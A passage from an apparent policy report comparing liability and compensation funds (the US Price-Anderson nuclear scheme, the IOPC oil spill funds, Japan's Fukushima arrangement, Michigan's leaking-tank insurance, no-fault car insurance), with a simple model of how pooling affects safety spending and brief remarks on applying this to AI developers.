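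Once a court finds that claims may exceed the liability limit, insurers and other payers need its permission to spend more than 15 per cent of that limit, or about $2.4 billion. The NRC must submit a plan for dividing what remains, including an amount for illnesses that may not appear for years. The court could put some kinds of claim ahead of others, whereas the oil funds handle a possible shortage by paying everyone the same fraction of their loss.

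### Why the Act is not a no-fault scheme

Under the Price-Anderson Act, whether a victim must prove fault depends on state law, on which federal court hears the case, and on how the NRC classifies the accident. So it is misleading to call the Act no-fault insurance, as people sometimes do. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the Act, does so in *Position Statement #54*, which compares the Act to no-fault car insurance and says that nobody has to determine who is at fault.

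As with a no-blame fund, victims don't have to work out which company caused the accident. The insurance covers anyone who may be legally liable, including the companies that designed, supplied or maintained the plant, so a victim can claim against the operator even if a valve manufacturer was at fault. But the victim may still have to show that somebody broke a legal duty.

For most accidents, liability under the Act follows the law of the state where the accident happened, unless that law conflicts with the Act. Almost all states now apply strict liability to nuclear accidents, according to the draft that Hanson approved. But most federal appeals courts that have considered the question use federal radiation limits as the standard of care, so a resident who says that a plant made her ill must show that it exceeded those limits. Much of the evidence will be in the operator's monitoring records.

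Two sisters in Missouri sued companies over radioactive material stored at a site there, and argued that they could win even if the companies had complied with federal limits. The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit allowed them to rely on state standards. On 18 May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) counted three appeals courts that disagree with the Eighth Circuit, while Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* counted five. The federal government told the Supreme Court that the Eighth Circuit was wrong, but advised it to wait for more decisions. For now, victims of identical accidents in Missouri and Pennsylvania could have to prove different things.

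The Act comes close to no-fault payment only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a category Congress added in 1966, when many states still required proof of negligence. The NRC must find that the accident released a substantial amount of radioactive material or caused substantial radiation off the site, and that it has done, or probably will do, substantial damage to people or property there. Under the NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000), either clinical evidence of radiation injury in at least five people or at least $5 million of damage can meet the damage test.

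If the NRC makes both findings, the operator and everyone else whom the insurance covers give up three kinds of defence:

- They can't argue that they took proper care, or that the victim's own conduct contributed to the harm.
- They can't claim the legal immunity that some charities and public bodies have.
- They can't argue that a victim sued too late, provided the suit began within three years of when the victim knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause.

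Operators can still argue that a victim failed to take reasonable steps to limit the loss, and they owe nothing to a person who deliberately caused the accident.

Even then, victims must still prove the cause, which can be impossible for a cancer. Suppose 200 people in a town would normally develop a certain cancer, and radiation from an accident adds another 20 cases. The chance that the accident caused any given patient's cancer is only 9 per cent. Most state courts ask whether the accident more likely than not caused the illness, so all 220 patients would lose, including the 20 whose cancer it did cause.

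A presidential commission studied this problem in 1990 and concluded that many deserving claims would fail under existing law. It rejected small payments to everyone exposed, because healthy people would receive a windfall and sick people too little. It also rejected requiring less proof from all claimants, which would make the industry pay for many cancers it hadn't caused. Another option was partial payment on weaker evidence, which in this example might give each patient 9 per cent of their loss. Congress held hearings on the commission's report but took no further action.

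After the Three Mile Island accident, victims filed more than 150 cases in various courts. In 1988 Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act so that the federal district court where an accident happens can hear all the claims. If a victim sues in a state court, the defendant or the NRC can have the case moved there. The chief judge can then appoint a panel of judges to group similar claims and decide which should come first. Hearing the claims together saves everyone from arguing the same facts in several courts, although victims lose the choice of a local one.

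Insurers and the government can also give victims emergency money before anyone has settled who is liable. Under the statute, these payments are not an admission of liability, and victims don't have to give up their right to sue to receive them. An operator's insurer can therefore pay for a family's hotel room without weakening the operator's position in court.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Insurers' representatives arrived in nearby Harrisburg the next day. The governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, though no one ordered an evacuation. On 31 March the insurers opened an office and paid out almost $12,000, and by 2 April they had advanced money to 2,400 people. In all, they paid about $1.2 million in evacuation expenses to 3,170 claimants, or roughly $380 each, and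 more than $92,000 in lost wages to 636 people. They asked families to return whatever they didn't spend, and received several thousand dollars back.

The lawsuits took much longer. In 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. The litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. By then the insurers had paid about $71 million. The draft report to Congress divides this into $42 million for claimants and $29 million for expenses, or about 69 cents in expenses for each dollar that reached a claimant. The oil funds spent about ten pence per pound on the *Princess Empress* claims. The two cases are very different, but one would expect such a gap, since the oil funds assess claims in an office and the insurers fought many of theirs in court.

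Residents near Three Mile Island never benefited from the waived defences, because in April 1980 the NRC decided that the accident, the worst at a reactor in US history, was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. In a statement, the commissioners said they didn't mean to play down its seriousness and admitted "some reservations about the criteria". Insurers eventually paid $71 million, well above the $5 million damage threshold, but the law also requires a substantial release of radiation.

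In July 1979, the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the NRC on behalf of five residents to classify the Three Mile Island accident as extraordinary, and to change the criteria however it classified the accident. The NRC proposed three alternative sets of criteria in 1985 but abandoned them all in 2000, agreeing with utilities and others that the existing criteria matched what Congress had intended. Public Citizen complained in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* that the decision left the reactor's owner free to use defences it would otherwise have lost. If a partial meltdown doesn't qualify, victims of most future accidents probably can't count on waivers of those defences either.

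All the money for Three Mile Island came from the primary layer, which then held $140 million. No accident has required money from the second layer. From 1957 to 2018, insurers paid about $522 million on all their nuclear liability policies, including some that the Act didn't require. That is good evidence that insurers can handle a moderate accident, but there is no comparable evidence that 95 reactor owners would pay billions of dollars, on time and for years, after a disaster at someone else's reactor.

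### Whether the ceiling is a subsidy

A limit on liability benefits operators even if no accident ever reaches it, because they don't have to insure against damage above it. Critics call this an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets. They point to the Fukushima accident of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation and the government had to intervene financially. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. It calculates that liability for a similar accident at three US reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of premiums. Congress would have to decide what to do about the other $42 billion or so.

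The draft report collected estimates that US operators made when applying to renew their plants' licences. The estimated cost outside the plant of the worst accident each operator modelled ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The $16.3 billion liability ceiling would cover the lowest estimate but leave $40.5 billion of the highest uncovered.

The annual subsidy from that gap also depends on how often such accidents happen. The draft puts the chance of damage to a reactor core at 0.05 over ten years. If that covers all 94 reactors then operating, the chance is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor each year. Most such accidents might do little harm outside the plant, as at Three Mile Island. If one in ten did $56.8 billion of damage, the expected uncovered damage would be about $215,000 per reactor per year. If only one in a hundred did, it would be about $21,500. The American Nuclear Society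 estimates the damage from Fukushima at more than $200 billion. If one core accident in ten did $200 billion of damage under a single $16.3 billion ceiling, the expected uncovered damage would be about $980,000 per reactor per year.

These calculations are rough, and different plausible assumptions can change the answer by a factor of 45. They also understate what full insurance would cost, because insurers charge more than the expected loss when a single claim could ruin them.

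The American Nuclear Society replies that the Act has cost taxpayers very little. It adds that the government runs similar schemes for floods, crop failures and bank collapses, and that the law also limits liability for oil spills and medical malpractice. But the lack of payouts is weak evidence, because both sides should expect a clean record. Even if one core accident in ten were catastrophic, a fleet of 94 reactors would have only about a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident in 60 years.

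Supporters also argue that companies would not have built or supplied reactors without the ceiling. This seems to conflict with the claim that the ceiling costs almost nothing, but they could both be true, because a loss can be too unlikely to cost much on average and still be large enough to keep a company out of the business. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the original $560 million limit as a rational way to encourage private companies to build plants.

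Much of the disagreement over the Act comes from comparing it with different alternatives. Critics compare it with an operator fully insured against the worst accident. Supporters can compare it with an operator that has unlimited liability and goes bankrupt, in which case victims might receive much less than $16.3 billion. The pool improves on bankruptcy, but it doesn't require a cap on what the operator at fault owes. Congress could have required the same premiums for every reactor and also left that operator liable for the rest, up to the value of its assets. Under the Act, the owner of a reactor that caused a $56.8 billion accident would owe a premium of $165.9 million, the same amount owed for every other reactor in the pool.

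## What happens to the party at fault after victims are paid

The oil spill funds can pay victims before anyone knows who caused a spill because they take over the legal claims of the people they pay, which is called subrogation. If a fund pays a fisherman €10,000, it can pursue whoever owed him that money, with the same rights he had. The US nuclear scheme has almost no equivalent, and Japan instead charges the operator that had the accident an extra amount.

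The *Agia Zoni II*, a 45-year-old Greek tanker, sank at anchor near Piraeus in good weather in September 2017 and released about 500 tonnes of oil. One investigation concluded that it sank after an explosion, and another that it sank after its ballast valves were opened (IOPC Funds, 2025). The 1992 Fund paid claims without waiting for the cause to be settled, and by March 2026 it had paid €16.92 million on 192 claims.

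In May 2025 a criminal court in Piraeus voted four to three to convict the ship's master, the owning company's manager and the managing director of a clean-up contractor of sinking the ship. According to the indictment, they wanted to cause extensive pollution and profit from cleaning it up. The court gave them suspended sentences of 12 years, and the case is now under appeal. IOPC Funds reported that the Fund won't pay the contractor's claims until the criminal case ends, but is still handling everyone else's.

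### Whom the oil funds can sue

A fund first tries to recover its money from the shipowner or its insurer, but the owner's liability cap usually limits the amount. For the *Agia Zoni II*, the cap was about €5.5 million, and the Fund couldn't claim even its full share of that because Greek law required claims by 5 May 2018. That was less than eight months after the sinking, and the Fund was still paying victims. It later tried to claim about €798,000 more, but a Greek appeals court rejected this in late 2025.

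The treaties also protect many other people who might be at fault. Under a rule called channelling, victims can't sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer that hired the ship, or others who perform services for it. These people lose their protection if they cause the damage intentionally or recklessly, the same grounds on which a shipowner loses its cap. A fund that takes over a victim's claim is bound by the same rule.

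Channelling doesn't protect the owner of another ship that causes a collision. IOPC Funds' *Decision ID* (1992) records that the 1971 Fund authorised a suit against the owner of the *Moby Prince*, a ferry that had collided with a tanker. It would sue unless the Italian inquiry into the cause showed that the Fund had no grounds.

Recourse also has to be worth the expense. In another case, described in IOPC Funds' *Decision ID* (1999), member states agreed that even investigating a possible claim against the shipowner would be "very costly and difficult". A fund that wins may still not collect. The 1971 Fund won a judgment in Guadeloupe against the insurer of a ship called the *Vistabella*, but in July 2012 a foreign court refused to enforce it. According to InterManager's *IMO Updates*, that court objected to the French courts having taken the case.

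The reimbursements that shipowners agreed to in 2006, such as the one for the *Bow Jubail*, are much simpler to collect because nobody has to prove that the owner was careless.

### When a shipowner loses its limit

A shipowner keeps its liability cap even if it was careless. To remove the cap, a claimant must prove that the owner itself intended the damage, or was reckless and knew that damage was probable. For a company, this generally means proving what its senior managers did and knew. A captain's mistake isn't enough, and a manager's knowledge that the hull was corroded may not be either, since he may have thought it would survive another voyage.

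Under the 1969 treaty, the owner's own fault was enough to remove the cap. Governments made the test harder to meet when they raised the cap.

A recent English case suggests how hard such a test is to meet. In 2025 the containership *Solong* hit an anchored tanker, the *Stena Immaculate*. The tanker's owner and charterer argued that the *Solong*'s owners had known enough to lose their limit on liability, but the Admiralty Court let them keep it in May 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Permits Liabilities Limitation in Solong-Stena Immaculate 2025 Allision* (2026). The case fell under a separate treaty with almost the same test.

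In the earlier example of a tanker that did 300 million SDR of damage off France, the owner's liability was capped at 32.9 million. Without the cap, the owner would owe the full 300 million. But many tankers belong to companies that own nothing else, and under the oil treaty the insurer's liability stays capped even when the owner's does not. A fund that defeats the owner's cap could therefore be left with a claim against a company whose only asset has sunk.

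### The *Erika* and the *Prestige*

Two large spills of heavy fuel oil led to court cases that tested these rules. The figures for payments and limits come from IOPC Funds (2015) and IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025).

| | *Erika* | *Prestige* |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the spill | December 1999 | November 2002 |
| Oil spilled | About 19,800 tonnes | About 63,200 tonnes |
| Owner's cap | €12.8 million | €22.8 million |
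| Total available under the treaties | €184.8 million | €171.5 million |
| Total paid under the treaties | €129.7 million | €170.7 million |
| Damages set by criminal courts | €203.8 million | €1,439.1 million, plus interest |

The *Erika* broke up in the Bay of Biscay and polluted about 400 kilometres of French coast. IOPC Funds (2003) reported that victims had filed 6,700 claims by April 2003. The 1992 Fund was then paying 80 per cent of each assessed loss, while court-appointed experts were still studying the cause.

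The criminal case took much longer. In March 2010 the Paris appeals court upheld the convictions of four defendants for causing pollution: the shipowner's representative; the president of the company that managed the ship; the oil company Total, which had chartered it; and Registro Italiano Navale (RINA), a private classification society that inspects ships and had certified this one as sound. The court fined Total €375,000, a small fraction of the damages, which IOPC Funds (2019) divided into €165.4 million for material losses, €34.1 million for moral damage and €4.3 million for purely ecological harm. The Fund does not pay for moral damage or purely ecological harm.

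Three French courts reached different conclusions about channelling. The CMI Database, a collection of rulings on maritime treaties, records that the trial court refused to let any defendant rely on it. The appeals court protected Total, as the charterer, but left the other three defendants liable. In September 2012 the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, decided that channelling could protect all four but that they had lost the protection by acting recklessly, which made Total liable as well.

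The trial court had also decided that one claimant's settlement with the Fund didn't release the other defendants. Victims could therefore accept the Fund's money without giving up their claims against Total or RINA.

Most claimants in the criminal case didn't have to wait for the final ruling. In October 2011 the Fund, the shipowner's insurer, RINA and Total signed a settlement intended to pay the claimants as soon as possible. Baird Maritime's *Global settlement reached over ‘Erika’ incident* reports that the four also gave up all claims against one another over the spill. By the time of the 2012 ruling, Total had paid €171 million. ITIC (2024), which insures transport professionals, put RINA's payment at €35.8 million, although press reports put it at about €30 million.

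The Fund also benefited. IOPC Funds' *Decision ID* (2011) says the settling parties' contributions would let the Fund reimburse the companies that had paid its levy. The Fund closed the case in 2015, almost 16 years after the ship sank.

The *Erika* rulings gave oil companies a reason to hire safe ships that the Fund's flat levy does not provide. The courts faulted Total for how it had checked the *Erika* before hiring it, and that mistake cost the company far more than the levy would have.

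The *Prestige* led to a much larger award, but victims have received only a small part of it. The ship began to break up off north-western Spain in bad weather. ITIC's *PRESTIGE* reports that the crew sought refuge in a Spanish port, but the authorities ordered the ship out to sea, where it sank. Claims far exceeded the money available under the treaties. In the Spanish case, the claimants' share was 15.22 per cent of their established losses. Some smaller claimants in France received 30 per cent because the French government had agreed to be paid last.

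A Spanish court at first convicted the ship's master only of disobedience. In January 2016 the Supreme Court found him criminally liable for the environmental damage, and decided that the owner couldn't limit its liability. It also held the insurer, the London P&I Club, liable up to the policy limit of $1 billion (Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023)). In December 2018 it set the damages, which after corrections came to €1,439.1 million. That total included €554.1 million for environmental and moral damage that the Fund doesn't cover.

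The London P&I Club has paid €22.8 million into court, which equals the owner's original cap and is about 1.6 per cent of the award. The club's rules required the owner to pay victims in full before the club owed anything, and required disputes to go to arbitration. Cyprus Shipping News' *Prestige oil spill aftermath continues to linger* (2023) reports that the club won two arbitration awards in 2013, which Spain and France failed to overturn in the English courts. Arbitration Law Monthly's *Arbitration and third parties* reports that the dispute was back in the English Court of Appeal in 2024.

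Spain also sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), the classification society that had certified the *Prestige*, for $5 billion in New York. In August 2012 a US appeals court rejected the claim because Spain hadn't produced enough evidence that ABS had been reckless. The 1992 Fund sued ABS in Bordeaux two months later. Because it had taken over Spain's rights, the Fund had to accept that the US ruling bound it too, and it gave up trying to recover what it had paid in Spain. That left a claim for €14.4 million, about a tenth of what the Fund had paid out, on behalf of French claimants and the Portuguese state.

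In February 2025 the Bordeaux court dismissed the Fund's claim against ABS as too late, applying the oil treaty's six-year deadline, which had expired in 2008. According to IOPC Funds (2025), the Fund had appealed by that November, arguing that French law applies instead and gives it ten years. Twenty-three years after the sinking, the French courts had not considered whether ABS was negligent.

Victims of both spills would have waited more than a decade if payment had depended on these courts. The chance of recovering money depended mainly on who could pay. Total and RINA could, and they settled. The *Prestige*'s owner faces unlimited liability in theory, and the claims against its insurer and ABS have led to years of argument about arbitration, deadlines and which country's law applies.

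### Nuclear accidents in the United States and Japan

Under the US nuclear scheme, the pool can sue almost nobody, because its insurance covers everyone who may be liable and an insurer generally can't sue the people it insures. Other reactor owners therefore pay retrospective premiums that they are unlikely to recover from the company at fault. Regulators can still fine that company or revoke its licence.

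Japan makes the operator responsible for a nuclear accident pay more than other operators, without requiring proof that it was careless. Its law makes nuclear operators strictly liable, with no upper limit, but Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) couldn't have paid for the Fukushima accident of March 2011 by itself. Later that year parliament created a public corporation that gives TEPCO money to compensate victims. The corporation recovers the money through a general contribution from every nuclear operator each year and an additional special contribution from TEPCO.

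For the year to March 2014, the general contributions came to ¥163 billion, of which TEPCO paid about 35 per cent. TEPCO also paid a special contribution of ¥50 billion, which brought its share of the total to about half. Companies that hadn't caused the accident paid the rest. In December 2023 the government estimated that compensation would cost ¥9.2 trillion. At the 2014 rates, the industry would need about 43 years to pay that much.

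The special contribution depends on what TEPCO can afford, so it is a weaker penalty than a bill for all the damage. A company that knows it will pay according to its profits has less reason to fear a disaster that would otherwise bankrupt it. But victims need the company to stay in business, because it handles their claims and its earnings help to fund them.

Courts still had to consider who was to blame in a shareholder suit, which did not affect what victims could claim. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2025.

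### Recourse and evidence

Recourse gives firms a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to hide evidence after one. Suppose a fund has paid victims €100 million and can recover all of it from a shipping company if the fund proves the company was reckless. The fund has a 20 per cent chance of winning with the evidence already available, but the company's maintenance records would raise that to 60 per cent. Handing them over would therefore increase the company's expected bill from €20 million to €60 million.

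If the fund could recover only €10 million, handing over the records would cost the company €4 million instead of €40 million. But the expected penalty for running a dangerous ship would also fall by nine-tenths. Lowering the amount the fund can recover can't solve the problem, because it weakens the incentive to run a safe ship along with the incentive to withhold the records.

The *Erika* payments suggest that separating the decision to pay victims from the investigation of fault works well for victims, who don't need the operator's cooperation to prove that oil closed a fishery. It does much less to make the operator cooperate, because evidence gathered for one purpose can be used for another. In the ABS case, the Fund relied on a Spanish court's view, based on expert testimony in the criminal trial, that ABS had been grossly negligent. In Greece, the Fund's lawyers obtained copies of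 the criminal file on the *Agia Zoni II*.

The Greek judges who sent that case to trial said the clean-up company's staff had tried to keep the authorities' representatives away from the wreck. Fear of prison would explain this better than fear of recourse, and a fund can't remove the fear of prison by paying victims promptly.

Recourse can also slow payment. After losing part of its claim to the *Agia Zoni II* owner's money, the 1992 Fund's director said the Fund would be cautious about paying claims it might not be able to recover. A fund may also have to accuse someone long before investigators have finished, if the six-year limit applies to suits like the one against ABS. In the *Prestige* case, the Spanish Supreme Court ruled on the master's guilt more than 13 years after the ship sank.

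A fund could separate the two more completely by agreeing not to use a firm's statements to safety investigators as evidence in a recourse claim. The firm could then speak more freely, but the fund would lose some of its best evidence, and prosecutors might still use the statements. The fund could also limit recourse to reckless conduct. A firm that had made an ordinary mistake would then have less to fear from admitting it, if it could predict whether a court would consider the mistake reckless. Total couldn't have been sure, since the French courts changed their minds twice about whether it was protected.

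Japan's special contribution avoids this difficulty because TEPCO has to pay it whether or not there is evidence of carelessness. That works when everyone knows whose reactor failed. But an AI developer might be the only company with logs showing that its system caused an accident, and a surcharge on whoever caused the harm would give it a reason to withhold those logs.

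## What pooling does to the incentive to prevent accidents

A surcharge on whoever caused an accident can tempt a firm to withhold evidence, but without one the firm has less reason to prevent accidents. The size of this effect depends on how the fund divides its costs. Economists have measured it at petrol stations and on roads, and a small model helps explain their findings.

### How much a firm spends on safety

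As in Shavell's model, a firm chooses its yearly safety spending, *x*, to keep its expected total cost as low as possible:

*x + p(x) × L*

*p(x)* is again the yearly chance of an accident, and *L* is the part of the harm that the firm itself pays for. Bankruptcy reduces *L*, and so does a fund that charges other firms for part of the harm.

The example that follows is invented. An accident does $1,000 million of harm, and the yearly chance of one is

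*p(x) = 0.02 / (1 + x)*

with *x* in millions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing on safety therefore has a 2 per cent chance of an accident each year. The first $1 million halves the chance to 1 per cent, and it takes another $2 million to halve it again.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar in expected bills. At any level of spending, an extra dollar saves 0.02 × *L* / (1 + *x*)² dollars. Setting that equal to one gives

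*1 + x = √(0.02 × L)*

For a firm that must pay the full $1,000 million and has the money to do so, the right-hand side is the square root of 20, or about 4.47. The firm spends $3.47 million a year and has a 0.45 per cent chance of an accident. This is also the best result for society.

A firm with only $200 million in assets can't lose more than that, so *L* is 200. It spends $1 million a year, its chance of an accident is 1 per cent, and after an accident victims recover a fifth of their losses.

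### Three ways to pool the loss

If this firm joins a pool with nine others like it and the ten split every loss equally, each pays $100 million after an accident, whoever caused it. Victims receive everything they are owed. But a firm's own precautions now save it only a tenth of the harm they prevent, so it cuts its safety spending to about $410,000 and its chance of an accident rises to 1.41 per cent.

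The pool could instead pay only after the firm at fault has used up its own $200 million. The other nine members would then pay about $89 million each, and victims would still receive full payment. The chance of an accident would stay at 1 per cent, because the firm at fault would lose as much as it would without a pool.

In the third version, the pool pays the whole loss but charges each member a yearly contribution equal to the average harm that member causes, which is $1,000 million times its own *p(x)*. Because a firm that becomes safer pays less straight away, it makes the same choice as a firm facing the full bill, and the chance of an accident returns to 0.45 per cent.

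| Arrangement | Safety spending per year | Chance of an accident per year | Victims receive | Average yearly cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm can pay in full | $3.47 million | 0.45% | $1,000 million | $7.9 million |
| Firm has $200 million, no pool | $1 million | 1% | $200 million | $11 million |
| Ten members split every loss equally | $0.41 million | 1.41% | $1,000 million | $14.6 million |
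| Pool pays after the firm's $200 million | $1 million | 1% | $1,000 million | $11 million |
| Exact risk-based contributions | $3.47 million | 0.45% | $1,000 million | $7.9 million |

The last column is one firm's safety spending plus the average harm it causes, whoever pays for that harm. By this measure, the equal split is worse than having no pool, although victims would prefer the equal split after an accident.

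Firms that could have paid for their own accidents lose the most incentive, as with the ten developers in the earlier example. Joining such a pool more than triples a rich firm's chance of an accident, from 0.45 to 1.41 per cent. The chance rises by about two-fifths for the firm with $200 million. Trout similarly argues that insurance's effect on safety depends on how distorted a firm's incentives were before it bought any.

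A larger pool weakens the incentive further. With 20 members, each pays $50 million after an accident, and even the first dollar a firm spends on safety saves it only a dollar. The firm might as well spend nothing, which leaves the chance of an accident at 2 per cent. No member gains by spending more alone, but all would be better off if they all spent more, so they have a reason to watch one another.

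The owners of the 95 reactors in the US nuclear pool still spend money on safety, partly because regulators require a great deal of it and partly because an accident can destroy the owner's own plant. Suppose the accident in the example also did $500 million of uninsured damage to the property of the firm that caused it. A rich firm that paid for everything would then face a loss of $1,500 million and would take enough precautions to reduce the chance of an accident to 0.37 per cent. In the ten-member pool with an equal split, it would still face a loss of $600 million, and the chance would rise only to 0.58 per cent. Pooling therefore does less harm in industries where accidents hurt the firms that cause them. AI developers may lack this incentive, because an agent can wreck a stranger's servers without damaging its developer's own computers.

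The exact percentages depend on the formula for *p(x)*, which I chose because it is easy to solve, and real precautions won't follow it.

### What a fund must know to charge for risk

Risk-based contributions give even firms that couldn't pay for an accident a reason to prevent one. A firm with $200 million could not pay a $1,000 million bill, but it could afford the contribution in the example, about $4.5 million a year, and could lower that amount by being careful.

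To set the contribution exactly, the fund needs to know in advance how much harm an accident would do, what precautions each firm is taking, and how far each precaution reduces the chance of an accident. It also has to keep this information up to date, because a firm could otherwise install a safeguard for the annual inspection and switch it off the following week.

Missing an improvement in safety does more harm than overcharging every firm by the same amount. If the fund charged every firm $2 million a year too much, each would still save the same amount by becoming safer, so the incentive would survive as long as the firms could afford to pay. But if contributions fell by only half as much as the danger did, firms would act as if an accident cost them $500 million, and the chance of an accident would be 0.63 per cent. That is still well below the 1.41 per cent under a flat contribution,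 so a fund with fairly poor information can do a lot of good by charging for the risks it can see.

Accident records won't provide much of this information when accidents are rare. If ten careless firms each had a 1.41 per cent yearly chance of an accident, there would be about a 24 per cent chance that none of them had one in ten years. For ten firms with the best level of care, the chance is about 64 per cent. The fund could therefore learn little from a decade without an accident about whether its members were careful, and even less about any one of them. It would have to rely on inspections, tests and near misses.

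### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks are easier to study because they leak often. Most are under petrol stations, and rust is the usual cause of leaks. An owner can prevent most leaks by replacing bare steel tanks with fibreglass or double-walled ones, but this is expensive.

From the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to carry at least $1 million of cover for each leak or to join a state fund offering similar cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up nearly identical funds in 1988 or 1989. The funds paid for site clean-up and for damage to other people. Most of the money came from a fuel tax, so most of the cost fell on people other than tank owners. Owners in such funds typically paid a flat $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new fibreglass or 30-year-old steel.

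The funds could refuse to pay owners who broke the technical rules for tanks, but they often paid anyway, according to an official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates the tanks. He explained that "assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice".

By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan would have needed another $234 million, and voters opposed a higher tax, so the legislature closed the fund to new claims. From 1 July 1995, tank owners in Michigan had to buy private insurance.

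*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states before and after the change. It used records from 1990 to 2003 for about 236,000 tanks, including tanks that had since closed, and the records identified which station had reported each leak. Almost every owner joined a state fund where one was available, so the comparison wasn't distorted by careless owners choosing the fund and careful ones choosing insurance. That problem has spoiled other studies. In Kansas, for example, banks that joined a state deposit insurance scheme failed more often than banks that didn't, but nobody could tell whether the insurance had made them reckless or they had been reckless before they joined.

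Private insurers charged very different prices depending on a tank's age and construction. In 2004 Zurich, a large insurer, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997 three new fibreglass tanks cost between $825 and $1,350 a year to insure. For three bare steel tanks from 1975, two insurers quoted $3,800 and $5,610, and a third refused to cover them.

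These prices were high enough to change what a sensible owner would do. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, with later savings discounted at 5 per cent a year. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, while bringing the work forward cost about $2,700 on the study's assumptions about building costs and interest rates. An owner in Illinois faced much the same cost but would not have saved anything on premiums.

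Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules required leak detectors by 1993 and protection against rust by 1998. They fell furthest in Michigan.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 60.6% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46.2% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49.0% |

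Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's original rate. That is about 400 fewer leaks a year, and more than 3,000 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per cleanup, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs, not counting any benefit to people who would have drunk the contaminated water.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout the period. At these stations, the average number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31 per cent in Illinois. The rest came from stations that closed. The two states lost almost the same share of their stations, but Michigan's leakiest closed sooner.

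### Fewer leaks or fewer reports

The study counts the leaks that owners reported or regulators found. Private insurance could therefore have produced the same figures by leading owners to hide leaks, without making any tanks safer.

Yin and colleagues consider this unlikely for three reasons. First, regulators would probably have found a hidden leak. Michigan and Illinois inspected between 30 and 40 per cent of sites each year, and an owner who closed or replaced a tank had to have the ground checked. Buyers also tested the soil before buying a station.

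The second is the penalty for hiding a leak. Federal law set a fine of $11,000 for each day that an owner failed to report one, so an owner who waited a month could owe $330,000. An insurer could also cancel the coverage of an owner who had lied about past leaks, leaving the owner to pay for the whole cleanup.

Finally, reporting a leak was cheap. Most of the cost to an owner, such as lost business during the cleanup, was the same under either system. The main differences were the deductible, the part of the cost the owner pays before the insurer does, and the higher premium afterwards. Zurich added 10 to 20 per cent to the premium after a leak. For three 25-year-old single-walled tanks, at its top rate for that age, this added $414 to $828 a year, which was small compared with a $125,000 cleanup paid for by the insurer.

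EPA officials also told the researchers that they had no evidence that owners with insurance and owners in state funds reported leaks differently. But Yin and colleagues had no direct count of unreported leaks, and they accept that they can't completely rule out that owners in Michigan hid more of them. The best reason to believe their result is that the number of old tanks in the ground fell, which hiding leaks would not have caused.

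The study has other weaknesses. Only one of the three states switched, and the published margins of error account for mistakes in the records but not for the possibility that something else changed in Michigan at about the same time. Michigan also began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because if Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites, and the actual rate was 27 per cent below that. The Indiana comparison is less reliable, because the state's records lack installation dates for 64 per cent of its tanks.

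Nine other states closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007, and the researchers urged others to repeat the study in those states. Until someone does, the estimate of more than 20 per cent is a good one, but it comes from a single state.

Compulsory insurance may suit small firms particularly well. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that a small tank owner can escape a fine by going bankrupt and can ignore a safety rule if the regulator has too few staff to check. Checking that the owner has insurance takes much less work, and the insurer has its own reasons to care about the tank. They also find that insurance reduced toxic releases from tanks.

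### No-fault car insurance and road deaths

Motor insurance provides evidence on a different change, the move to no-fault insurance. Under this system, an injured driver's own insurer pays, whoever caused the crash, and the driver gives up some or all of the right to sue. In most places people can still sue over injuries above a certain cost or severity. Massachusetts was the first US state to adopt no-fault car insurance, in 1971, and 16 states had it by 1975.

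Under no-fault, a careless driver has less to fear from hurting someone else. But drivers also risk their own lives, and most of those who could be sued already had insurance, so no-fault could plausibly have no effect on how carefully people drive.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) estimated that limits on the right to sue raised road deaths by about 6 per cent. The estimate used records from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998.

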